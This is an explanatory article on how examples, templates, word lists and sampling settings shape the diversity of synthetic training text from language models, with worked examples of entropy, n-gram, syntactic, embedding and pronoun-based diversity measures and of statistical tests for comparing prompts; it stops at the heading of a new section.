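# How examples, word lists and other prompt choices change the diversity of text generated by language models

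## How language models are prompted to write training data

Synthetic text is text that a language model writes for use as data, usually to train or test another model. Developers use it when real text is scarce, costly to label or too private to share. The generator is the model that writes the text, and a downstream model is a model trained on that text. The prompt is everything the developer sends to the generator, from a one-line request to several pages of instructions and examples.

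A language model can write thousands of documents in an afternoon, but they tend to resemble one another more than documents by thousands of people would. The same first names and opening sentences recur. How often they recur depends partly on which examples the prompt contains, which words the model is told to use, and sometimes the order in which the prompt lists them.

### From prompt to text

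A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually split into several. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each draw affects the ones after it, so a different name in the first sentence can lead to a different story. A generator's output distribution gives the probability of each possible whole text for a given prompt or set of prompts.

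Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, written T. In the formula that *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses, the software divides every score by T before it applies softmax, so a token with score z_i has the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a model has just written "The lighthouse keeper was called" and only three names can follow. At a temperature of T = 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, Elias has a probability of 0.60, Thomas 0.30 and Maren 0.10. These become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. At T = 0 the model always picks Elias. Many developers also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for instance, used a temperature of 0.7 and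 a p of 0.95 for its corpora. Both settings make the text more predictable than sampling from the model's own probabilities would.

Raising the temperature may add little diversity because it acts on one token at a time. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on models that choose actions, points out that samples drawn at a high temperature may differ in wording and still amount to the same action. In a story, the adjectives may change while the plot stays the same. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, raised the temperature of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 1 to 1.5 and had another model rate how much its answers to the same request differed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose from 2.11 to 2.35 on one set of requests and fell from 2.44 to 2.36 on another. They also cut off the least likely tokens at the higher setting, which probably reduced the effect of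 raising the temperature.

Some current models do not let developers adjust temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p from a request whenever the model reasons before it answers, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out both settings. With these models, developers who want more varied text can adjust little except the prompt.

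### Base models, post-training and examples

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents, so a user can get a recipe from it by giving it the beginning of one. Developers then train the base model on instructions and on people's preferences between answers. This later stage, called post-training, turns it into an assistant that writes a recipe on request.

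Post-training also changes the probabilities a model gives to tokens. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a model is fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, which means roughly that when it gives a token a probability of 30%, that token comes next about 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they want, tends to make the model less well calibrated. So although an assistant is easier to instruct than a base model, it is a less accurate guide to how often people write one thing or another.

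Either kind of model can also learn from samples in the prompt, which together are called the prompt's example set. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot generation. A zero-shot prompt contains only a description of the task, a one-shot prompt includes one sample, and a few-shot prompt includes several, typically three to five. The samples don't change the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and affect only the current call, but their effect on that call can be large. The generator may copy their length, tone and sentence patterns as well as the format that the developer meant to show.

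### A pipeline, step by step

Most methods for making synthetic text have two main stages, as Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, describe them: the developer collects many prompts and samples texts from them, then filters out the poor ones. Few developers write all those prompts by hand. They write a template with slots, such as:

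*Write a {length} letter from a {occupation} to a {recipient} about {problem}.*

A short program draws a value for each slot from a list, fills in the template and sends the finished prompt to the generator. With 2 lengths, 20 occupations, 10 recipients and 25 problems, this one-sentence template yields 10,000 different prompts. The program repeats this thousands of times and saves each reply. More code, or another model, then discards replies that are too short, off the subject or otherwise faulty, and the developer trains the downstream model on the remaining replies.

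*On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical prompt into a task description, a set of conditions with their values filled in, and a set of examples. Developers add the conditions largely because repeating a plain request tends to produce highly repetitive text, even at a high temperature. A condition can be a topic, a style or a length, or a few words that the text must contain, as in the prompts for TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories.

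Lehmann and Werthebach (2026), in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, used a more elaborate version to write German hospital discharge letters for testing software that removes personal details from medical records. Their program first chose a letter's style, length and difficulty, then the patient's age and sex, a medical specialty and diagnosis to suit them, and further attributes, sometimes more than fifty in all. The generator, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then used this profile to write a letter with placeholders for names and other personal details, and ordinary code filled in the placeholders. Of 1,150 letters, the checks removed 40 for broken placeholders and 91 for personal details that might have appeared in the text unmarked, which left 1,019.

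Filtering out letters with invented details can change the make-up of a corpus as well as its quality. The detail the generator invented most often was an age, mostly in letters whose profiles did not specify one. Letters whose profiles specified no age were therefore more likely to be discarded, so they were less common in the final corpus than planned.

Whatever the template, each call in a pipeline starts without the output of earlier calls. In a single long conversation, the generator's earlier replies remain in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. If a developer wants the generator to avoid earlier ideas in a pipeline, the program has to include those ideas in the next prompt.

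In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) measured how often a model repeats itself when given the same prompt many times. They sent GPT-5-mini one prompt 200 times, asking for five items each time, and compared the last 50 batches with the first 50. When the task was to write exam questions, 34% of the late items were near-duplicates in meaning of early ones. The share was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Each figure comes from one run. The model does not change between calls, so every batch is drawn from the same distribution. The progressive loss of diversity that Lingo and Chhajer describe occurs because there are more and more earlier items for a new one to repeat.

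### Where the variety in a corpus comes from

Because the calls are independent, a simple formula describes the corpus. Let X be the prompt and Y the text. If the program sends prompt x with probability p(x), and the generator replies to it with text y with probability p(y|x), then the probability of finding y at a random place in the unfiltered corpus is

p(y) = Σ_x p(x) p(y|x).

Statisticians call the resulting distribution of text a mixture. The developer directly controls p(x), the distribution of prompts, through the template and the lists that fill its slots. The language model determines p(y|x), the distribution of text y given a prompt x, which the developer can influence only through the prompt's wording and any available sampling settings.

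Entropy, written H and measured in bits, expresses how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when only one text is possible and one bit when two texts are equally likely, and every further doubling of equally likely texts adds a bit. The entropy of a mixture splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y).

The term H(Y|X) is the average entropy of the replies to a single prompt. The mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much information a text gives about which prompt produced it. A corpus therefore gets its variety from random sampling within each prompt and from differences between prompts.

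A small invented case shows the two at work. Imagine that a story can open in only two ways, with a storm or with the arrival of a stranger. Prompt A asks for a story about a sailor and gives a storm 95% of the time. Prompt B asks for one about an innkeeper and gives a stranger 95% of the time. Prompt C just asks for a story and gives each opening half the time. A thousand calls would then produce, on average:

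| Prompts sent | Storms | Strangers | Total entropy (bits) | Within one prompt | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 950 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| B every time | 50 | 950 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| A and B equally | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C every time | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Repeating prompt A a thousand times produces a monotonous corpus, and so does repeating prompt B. Alternating the two produces an even mix, although the generator is as predictable as before on each call. Repeating prompt C produces the same mix, with the variety coming entirely from differences among the generator's responses to that one prompt. Nobody could tell the two mixed corpora apart by reading them, but they need different repairs. A developer who loses prompt B, for example, loses most of the variety in the first corpus.

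The part of the diversity that comes from differences between prompts can't exceed the entropy of the prompts themselves, so two prompts contribute at most one bit and the 10,000 prompts for letters at most about 13.3. It can be far lower if the generator writes much the same letter for a plumber as for a judge. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, observed a similar failure in models they were training to carry out multi-step tasks. The models' written reasoning stayed varied for any one input but depended less and less on the input. Measuring entropy within each input missed the problem, so they instead took a piece of reasoning and checked which of 64 inputs made it most probable. When the reasoning doesn't depend on the input, this method picks the right input only about one time in 64.

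Zhang and colleagues measured how outlines affect the entropy of open-ended writing by Qwen3-4B. They had the model write short outlines, each a few keywords on matters such as tone and perspective, and then one answer per outline. Compared with answers to the plain request, the answers had lower entropy when the outline stayed fixed and higher total entropy when it changed each time. The estimate of total entropy uses ten outlines per request and tends to be too high, so the exact figure is unreliable. In another test, which avoids this problem, they made the outlines share more keywords, and the measured differences between the answers shrank in proportion. A detailed prompt thus tends to narrow what a model writes, and it makes a corpus more diverse only if the details change from call to call.

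### Collapsed, repetitive or merely different

Diversity collapse occurs when a generator's output is concentrated on far fewer kinds of text than people would write for the same request. It can happen from the start, with a single model whose weights never change. Model collapse is a different process, in which developers train a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the models gradually lose rare content and quality. One may contribute to the other, but a corpus full of near-identical exam questions is not evidence that anyone has trained a model on synthetic text.

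Repetition within a single text is a different problem from diversity collapse. A model can get stuck and write the same sentence five times in one letter, and a reader will notice at once. When diversity collapses, each letter can still be fluent and well made, so the problem may not be visible until someone compares many letters.

A prompt can also shift the distribution of generated text without narrowing it. The outputs of prompts A and B in the table have the same entropy but nearly opposite contents, so a developer who switched from one to the other and looked only at entropy would not notice that the topic of the training data had changed from storms to strangers. Havrilla and colleagues treat closeness to a target distribution as part of a dataset's quality, and coverage as its diversity. Lehmann and Werthebach shifted the distribution deliberately, adding rare illnesses and patients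 who share a name with a disease, because they wanted a hard test more than a faithful copy of a hospital's files.

Judging whether a distribution has narrowed requires a baseline. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) uses the models' own training text. The study gave three families of open models the first few tokens of passages from that text and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. For one family, OLMo, the real continuations had a spread equivalent to about 339 distinguishable outputs. The model's continuations had a spread of about 297 when the software sampled from its unaltered probabilities, and about 219 when it always took the most likely token. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the comparison is weak evidence about whole documents. A model could also match the figure of 339 with continuations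 that differ from the real ones, just as prompts A and B reach 0.29 bits with different stories.

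## How diversity and shifts between prompts are measured

The entropy of the storm and stranger stories was easy to calculate because they had only two possible openings. Whole texts, however, almost never repeat exactly. A thousand letters that each occur once have a measured entropy of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whether they are all original or differ only in a surname. Researchers therefore measure features of texts, such as their words, grammar, meaning or pronouns. A corpus that varies in one feature can still be repetitive in another.

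Six invented sentences, three from each of two prompts, will serve as an example.

- **Prompt 1:** The old sailor mended his net. The young baker sold her bread. The tired nurse closed her door.
- **Prompt 2:** The old sailor mended his net. Did the sailor mend his net? His net was old and torn.

Every sentence has six words, so length can't account for any difference in the scores.

### Words

The oldest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the number of running words:

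TTR = different words / all words.

Prompt 1 has 15 different words out of 18, a ratio of 0.83, and prompt 2 has 11 out of 18, or 0.61. Distinct-n is the same ratio for n-grams, the number of different n-grams divided by the total. Prompt 1 has 15 different word pairs out of 15 within its sentences, so its distinct-2 is 1.00. Prompt 2 has 13 out of 15, or 0.87, because "his net" occurs three times.

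Neither ratio depends on how unevenly a text uses its words. Take two passages of 100 words, each with 50 different words. One uses every word twice, and the other uses one word 51 times and the rest once. Both have a type-token ratio of 0.50. N-gram entropy does separate them:

H_n = −Σ_g p(g) log₂ p(g),

where p(g) is the share of all n-grams that are the n-gram g. For single words, the even passage has an entropy of 5.64 bits and the uneven one 3.75. The sentences from prompt 1 have 3.79 bits and those from prompt 2 have 3.31. But entropy computed over a whole corpus is the same whether a phrase recurs within one letter or across many, and only the second of these is a sign of diversity collapse.

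Self-BLEU compares the texts with one another. It builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation based on the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in reference texts:

BLEU = BP × exp((1/N) Σ_n ln p_n),

where p_n is that share for n-grams of length n, N is the longest length counted (usually four), and BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the references. To get Self-BLEU, researchers score each text against all the others and average the results, so a high value means repetition. With N = 2, prompt 2 scores 0.36. Prompt 1 scores 0, because no two of its sentences share a pair of words.

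Self-BLEU misses paraphrases, and its scores can fall in a narrow range. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) applied it to six models' summaries of 500 news articles. Every model scored between 0 and 0.047, and the journalists' summaries scored 0. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of texts. The same study estimated that scores of this type would take 48 to 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 instructions.

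The compression ratio is much quicker to compute. Software such as gzip shortens a file by replacing any string that has already occurred with a pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more:

CR = original size / compressed size.

A high compression ratio means low diversity. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, the ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most other scores based on n-grams. The paper recommends reporting it together with Self-BLEU, a compression ratio for grammar, and a self-repetition score based on how many other texts contain each four-word sequence. One weakness is that gzip only detects repeats within 32 kilobytes of each other, or about 5,000 words of English, so shuffling the texts can change the ratio.

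All these measures give one number for a corpus of one size. Researchers can also plot how the vocabulary grows as they read further into a corpus. Heaps' law describes the usual curve:

V(n) = K n^β, with β between 0 and 1,

where V(n) is the number of different words among the first n, and K and β are constants fitted to the corpus. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fitted such curves to human and synthetic answers and found that the human vocabulary grew much faster, whichever model wrote the synthetic text. The models' answers were on average about three times as long as the human ones, however. The same number of words therefore came from about three times as many human answers, and some of the extra vocabulary may simply reflect more subjects.

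### Why longer texts score lower

Heaps' law also explains the main defect of the ratio measures, their dependence on text length. If the vocabulary is K n^β, the type-token ratio is K n^(β−1), which falls as the text gets longer. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences alone had 2.37. A lower compression ratio indicates more diversity, so the same articles scored as more diverse when shortened.

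Nearly any change to a prompt can change the length of the reply, and length can itself affect diversity scores. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) reports substantially better diversity scores when the prompt set a length limit. The limit may have made the models repeat themselves less, or the scores may have improved partly because the texts were shorter.

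The simplest remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) therefore reports distinct-n at fixed sizes. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest also works, and it can reverse a ranking. StableLM's news summaries were the longest and had the highest compression ratio, 2.72 against 2.54 for Llama-2. After truncation, Llama-2 had the highest, 2.96 against 2.39 for StableLM. But truncation misses any repetition near the ends of texts, and researchers have to recompute every score when they add a shorter text.

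A moving average avoids throwing text away. MATTR, the moving-average type-token ratio, is the mean of the ratio over every window of, say, 50 consecutive words. It misses a phrase that recurs once every 200 words. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) divides the number of different n-grams, D, by the number one would expect from C random draws out of a vocabulary of V equally likely n-grams:

EAD = D / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

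*Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) uses both MATTR and EAD to compare synthetic and real passages of academic prose. EAD's correction is only approximate because it assumes that all words are equally likely, which is far from true in real text.

Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, proposed a correction for tasks with a known target length. Their penalty-adjusted type-token ratio (PATTR) adds the distance from the target to the denominator:

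PATTR = different words / (L + |L − L_T|),

where L is the number of words in the text and L_T is the target. Suppose a writer's vocabulary follows Heaps' law with K = 3 and β = 0.7, and the target is 400 words:

| Length in words | Different words | TTR | PATTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 199 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 378 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The type-token ratio favours the shortest text, while PATTR favours text at the target length, L_T. For any text shorter than the target, PATTR is the number of different words divided by the constant L_T, so it rises with length. The choice of target is therefore important.

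Deshpande and colleagues tested PATTR on video scripts by seven open models, each of which answered 12,000 prompts. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the number of formatting instructions moved the average script length between about 200 and 400 words. Across that model's scripts, PATTR's correlation with length was −0.42 for a target of 100 words, 0.03 for 275 and 0.91 for 400.

They also took sets of ten scripts written for the same request and checked how often the script with the best score was among the shortest quarter. If a score were unrelated to length, this would happen about 30% of the time, since three scripts out of ten normally fall in that group. With the compression ratio, it happened in 67% of sets for OLMo-2-13B, 37% for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for a Phi-3 model. MATTR was closer to chance, at 38%, 20% and 43%. PATTR favors texts near a target length rather than short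 texts in general. With a target of 400 words, the best-scoring script was among the shortest quarter in fewer than 1% of sets for OLMo and Llama and 21% for Phi. With a target of 200, the figure for Phi rose to 90%.

Like the type-token ratio, PATTR scores each text separately, so a thousand copies of a letter with a rich vocabulary would all get high scores. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the ten scripts ranked highest by PATTR resembled one another less than those chosen by MATTR or the compression ratio, but the formula doesn't guarantee the same result for other scripts.

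### Sentence patterns

In the invented corpus, prompt 1 scores better on every measure so far. A reader might disagree, because its three sentences have the same grammar: determiner, adjective, noun, verb, possessive, noun. This repetition is easy to find once software has labelled each word with its part of speech.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that occurs at least a set number of times in a corpus. In practice they took the 100 most common sequences of a given length, from four to eight words. One of their templates covers both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which have only the word "a" in common. They use three measures:

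- The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template.
- Templates per token is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words in a text.
- Part-of-speech compression (CR-POS) is the compression ratio of the corpus after its part-of-speech labels have replaced the words.

For the six sentences, a template can be any sequence of six labels that occurs at least twice under one prompt. The syntactic measures then contradict the lexical ones:

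| Measure | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.83 | 0.61 | Prompt 1 |
| Distinct-2, words | 1.00 | 0.87 | Prompt 1 |
| Entropy of single words, in bits | 3.79 | 3.31 | Prompt 1 |
| Self-BLEU, up to word pairs | 0 | 0.36 | Prompt 1 |
| Distinct-2, parts of speech | 0.33 | 0.67 | Prompt 2 |
| Template rate | 100% | 0% | Prompt 2 |
| Templates per token | 0.17 | 0 | Prompt 2 |

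Shaib and colleagues had models summarise film reviews and looked for templates of six words. About 95% of the models' summaries contained at least one, compared with 46% of the human summaries. But this share rises with length, because a longer text has more places for a template to occur. Counting templates per token makes the gap much smaller for some models. The human summaries had 0.040 templates per token, OLMo-7B and GPT-4o had 0.041, and Mistral-7B had 0.043, although Llama-3-70B had 0.151. The difference was clearer on news summaries, where the human summaries had 0.013 and the models' had 0.024 to 0.042.

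Some human writing is also full of templates. In the same study, 83% of human-written summaries of medical evidence contained one, because the genre follows strict conventions. A high rate should therefore be compared with the rate in human text of the same kind. The rate also hardly changes with temperature. About 97% of OLMo's film summaries contained a template at temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95.

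Part-of-speech labels record the order of words but not which word depends on which. To identify these dependencies, researchers use a parser, a program that represents each sentence as a tree. A dependency tree links each word to the word it modifies or completes. A constituency tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, so its depth measures how many phrases are nested within one another. Researchers can count the kinds of link in each sentence, measure the depth of the tree, and compare the distributions of these numbers in two corpora. The results depend on the parser's accuracy, and two sentences with equal counts may have quite different structures.

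*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compares whole syntax trees. The software labels each word with its part of speech, adds the labels of its neighbours in the tree, and repeats this so that each label describes a larger piece of the sentence. Two trees are close if they share many labels, and syntactic diversity is the average distance over all pairs of sentences. The paper also reports distinct-n, averaged over sequences of one to three words in samples of 40,000 n-grams, and a measure of diversity in meaning.

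The benchmark covers six open models of about seven billion parameters on five tasks, with 10,000 inputs each. Across these results, lexical diversity had a correlation of only 0.13 with syntactic diversity and −0.14 with diversity of meaning, while syntactic diversity and diversity of meaning had a correlation of 0.55. The disagreement in the table above is therefore common. For stories, the instruction-tuned models had higher lexical diversity than the base models but lower diversity of syntax and meaning. A developer who checked only distinct-n would conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied.

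People's stories scored higher than the models' on all three aspects of diversity. In everyday dialogues, however, the models' replies had more varied words and meanings than the human ones, which came from conversations scripted for learners of English.

### Meaning

To measure meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score is the average distance between pairs:

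D = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(e_i, e_j)),

where n is the number of texts, e_i is the vector of text i, and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, human answers averaged 0.971 and synthetic ones 0.951. Most pairs of texts in a broad corpus are about unrelated things, which pushes both averages towards 1 and leaves little room for a difference.

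An average over pairs can also hide duplicates. Imagine four texts consisting of two unrelated stories with two copies of each. Four of the six pairs have a distance of 1 and two have a distance of 0, so D = 0.67. Four different stories that each have a similarity of one third to the others also give D = 0.67. The Vendi score tells the two cases apart. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs, with 1 for the similarity of each text to itself, and uses the eigenvalues λ_i of K/n, a set of numbers that add up to 1:

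Vendi score = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i).

The result behaves like a count of distinct texts. It is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if none resembles another. The two pairs of copies score 2.0, and the four loosely related stories score 3.5.

D and the Vendi score both depend on the quality of the embeddings. Reif, Kahng and Petridis (2023), in *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models*, point out that embeddings mix meaning with grammar, which makes them less useful for finding repeated phrasing. They had a model expand a few hand-written examples into 500 requests for music recommendations. Many followed a pattern such as "music that sounds like nature", with different nouns each time. Embeddings may place such requests far apart because their subjects differ. Nonsense or off-topic text can also raise both scores, so researchers need to check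 quality separately.

Another model can judge diversity, as one did for Zhang and colleagues. It can assess plots or arguments, for which no formula exists, and some researchers have a model sort a corpus into clusters and score the result. But the ratings depend on the judge's instructions, and a model that is given ten stories at a time can't detect whether the same story recurs elsewhere in a corpus of a million. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also found it difficult to judge the diversity of sets of more than ten sentences.

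A score cannot show whether repetition is harmful. For example, the music requests included "best music from the 90s" and "best music from the 70s", and the developer wanted more requests like these to cover every decade.

### Pronouns

Pronouns need measures of their own because they are few and frequent. Changing every "he" in a corpus to "she" would hardly affect its type-token ratio or compression ratio. The simplest measure is a rate:

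rate per 1,000 words = 1,000 × occurrences of the pronoun / all words.

In the invented corpus, the text for each prompt has three possessive pronouns in 18 words, or 167 per 1,000. The text for prompt 1 has one "his" and two uses of "her", while all three are "his" for prompt 2, so a total for all pronouns would not show the shift.

A rate for each pronoun shows that shift, but not the share of characters who are women or men. Suppose a prompt produces 50 stories about women, with 30 feminine pronouns each, and 50 about men, with 10 masculine pronouns each. Three-quarters of the gendered pronouns are feminine, even though only half the main characters are women. This can happen when one group of stories is longer or uses more names in place of pronouns. To measure who the stories are about, it is better to count each text once and report the share whose main character is "she", "he", "they"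 or "I".

That requires coreference resolution, which matches each pronoun to the person it stands for. In "Dr Li told her brother that he should rest", the doctor is a woman, but a raw count gives one masculine and one feminine pronoun. "They" may mean one person or several. The last sentence from prompt 2, "His net was old and torn", doesn't name the net's owner. Software and language models can resolve many of these cases, but both may infer a character's gender from the occupation. That is a serious flaw in a study of stereotypes, so researchers should check a sample by hand and keep a category for characters whose gender the text leaves open.

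First-person narration causes a larger error. In a story told by a woman about her father, nearly every "he" refers to the father, and the narrator is "I" throughout. If a new prompt makes the generator write more stories in the first person, the rate of "she" may fall even if the number of heroines stays the same. To identify first-person stories by counting "I", one has to remove quoted speech first, because characters in third-person stories also say "I". One then has to record the narrator's gender separately where the text reveals it.

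### Testing whether two prompts differ

Two prompts with equal diversity scores may still produce different texts. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are, whether these are distributions of words, templates or main characters. With M as the average of the two,

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When a developer sends two prompts equally often, the divergence between their text distributions equals the mutual information between prompt and text, which was 0.71 bits for the sailor and innkeeper prompts.

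For the words of the six sentences, the divergence between prompt 1 and prompt 2 is 0.48 bits, which is not large for so few sentences. The first two sentences from prompt 1 differ from each other by 0.83 bits, because they share only the word "the". Small samples inflate the divergence because any word that has not occurred yet counts as absent.

A divergence also doesn't indicate which words have shifted. For that, researchers compare the odds of each word. If a word occurs a times among n₁ words from one prompt and b times among n₂ words from the other, the log-odds ratio is

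ln[(a + ½)/(n₁ − a + ½)] − ln[(b + ½)/(n₂ − b + ½)],

where the halves prevent division by zero. Its standard error is roughly √(1/(a + ½) + 1/(b + ½)), if the occurrences are independent. "His" occurs once under prompt 1 and three times under prompt 2, which gives −0.97 with a standard error of 0.98. A difference of one standard error is weak evidence of anything. A researcher who tests thousands of words also has to correct for the many that will stand out by chance.

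Log-odds apply to one word at a time, but in *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations of words. Their method, Spotlight, collects many outputs for each of two prompts, uses data-mining software to find sets of words that occur together in more texts of one group than the other, and shows these sets to a person, who then reads the texts that contain them. To test such software, they generated texts from a single prompt, split them into two halves and altered the halves by fixed rules, so that any systematic difference was one they had introduced.

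In one of these tests, half the doctors were men in one group of stories and 60% to 90% in the other. Premise, the program eventually chosen, found the difference at every level except 60%. With 80% men, it needed 50 stories per group and failed with ten. It had more trouble with longer phrases and often found only part of one. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found the difference in pronouns in groups of ten stories but couldn't process the full text of larger groups. Current models accept much longer inputs, so that limit matters less.

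When Hedderich and colleagues added the surname Smith to a request for a story about a doctor's day, Spotlight flagged the word "he". Closer inspection showed that 73% of the doctors were women before the change and 99% were men after it. A pattern can also point to a loss of diversity. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini, the name Juma dominated stories about a farmer in Kenya, whereas the older model had used a mixture of names.

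People are poor at spotting differences between groups of texts without help. Hedderich and colleagues showed about 50 participants two groups of ten short texts. Fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors' gender differed, and only 25% noticed that the crops differed in stories about farms. For the farm stories, 54% reported other differences, although only the crops differed systematically.

A same-prompt control protects against such false discoveries. The researcher generates two batches from one prompt, each as large as the batches in the main comparison, and computes the same score. Repeating this gives the range of differences that sampling alone produces, and only a difference outside that range is evidence of an effect. If there is no budget for extra batches, the researcher can pool the texts from both prompts, randomly split them into two groups many times, and count how often the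 random groups differ as much as the real ones. With only six texts, there are just ten ways to form two groups of three, so chance would match even the most extreme result one time in ten.

The researcher must deal out whole texts, because the sentences of one story share its characters and setting. And if the question is about a type of prompt, such as prompts with a word list, the unit has to be the prompt. Suppose a study uses 20 requests and generates 50 stories of 30 sentences for each. It has 30,000 sentences, but sentences from the same request resemble one another. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

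N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of sentences, m is the number per request and ρ is the correlation between sentences from the same request. With m = 1,500 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 30,000 sentences carry about as much information as 395 independent ones.

To allow for this, a researcher can draw 20 requests at random with replacement, keep all the texts that belong to each, recompute the difference, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. If the study ran every request both with and without a word list, the two versions should stay together in each draw. This method works for averages such as pronoun rates but is unsafe for distinct-n or Self-BLEU, because a request drawn twice adds exact copies of its texts and makes the corpus look repetitive. Randomly swapping the labels "with" and "without" within each pair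 is better for those measures because it creates no copies.

A comparison of just two prompts, however many texts it includes, supports a conclusion only about those two wordings.

### What averages miss

Even a careful test can miss a large change if it compares only averages. *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) had open models rewrite three large collections of human text. For Wikipedia, the models received the topic and first 256 words of an article and wrote the rest. For news, they received the title and first 180 words. For "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a forum where people ask for simple explanations, they received only the question.

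One of the measures was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

| Text | Mean grade | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, people | 12.6 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| News, Llama 2 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| News, Llama 3.3 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Wikipedia, people | 10.8 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
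| Wikipedia, Llama 2 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 2.1 |

Llama 2's articles had almost the same mean as the human-written news articles. Their standard deviation was about a quarter as large, so Llama 2 wrote far fewer articles that were unusually easy or hard.

Style probably doesn't explain all of that contrast. Ju and colleagues computed the grades before cleaning the data, and news pages copied from the web may contain lists or menus that the formula counts as very long sentences. The regenerated articles were also longer, at about 720 words compared with 535, and an average over more sentences varies less between articles.

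The measures for single sentences avoid the second problem, and Ju and colleagues computed them on cleaned text. For each sentence, they counted the kinds of dependency link and the kinds of phrase, and measured the depth of the constituency tree and the Yngve score, which is higher when clauses or long phrases come early in the sentence. The models' distributions were narrower than the human ones in every case except tree depth on ELI5. The human text had a long tail of sentences with very high Yngve scores or many kinds of phrase, and this tail was smaller in the models' versions.

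For Llama, the mean Yngve score rose on Wikipedia and fell slightly on news and ELI5. Comparing means pooled across the three collections might therefore show almost no change, even though all three became less varied.

Guo and colleagues found a similar loss when they measured the overlap between sentence trees from human stories and those from six models. At least 99% of each model's trees fell within the range of human ones, but the share of human trees that fell within a model's range ran from 35% for Llama to 75% for Qwen. Nearly every sentence the models wrote had a structure that a person might use, but many structures that people used were missing.

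A developer comparing two prompts can catch such losses by reporting the standard deviation and the 5th and 95th percentiles of each measure along with its mean. Estimating these percentiles takes more data than estimating the mean, because only five stories in a sample of 100 lie beyond the 95th percentile, and a few odd ones can shift it substantially.

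## Why repeated calls with one prompt give similar texts

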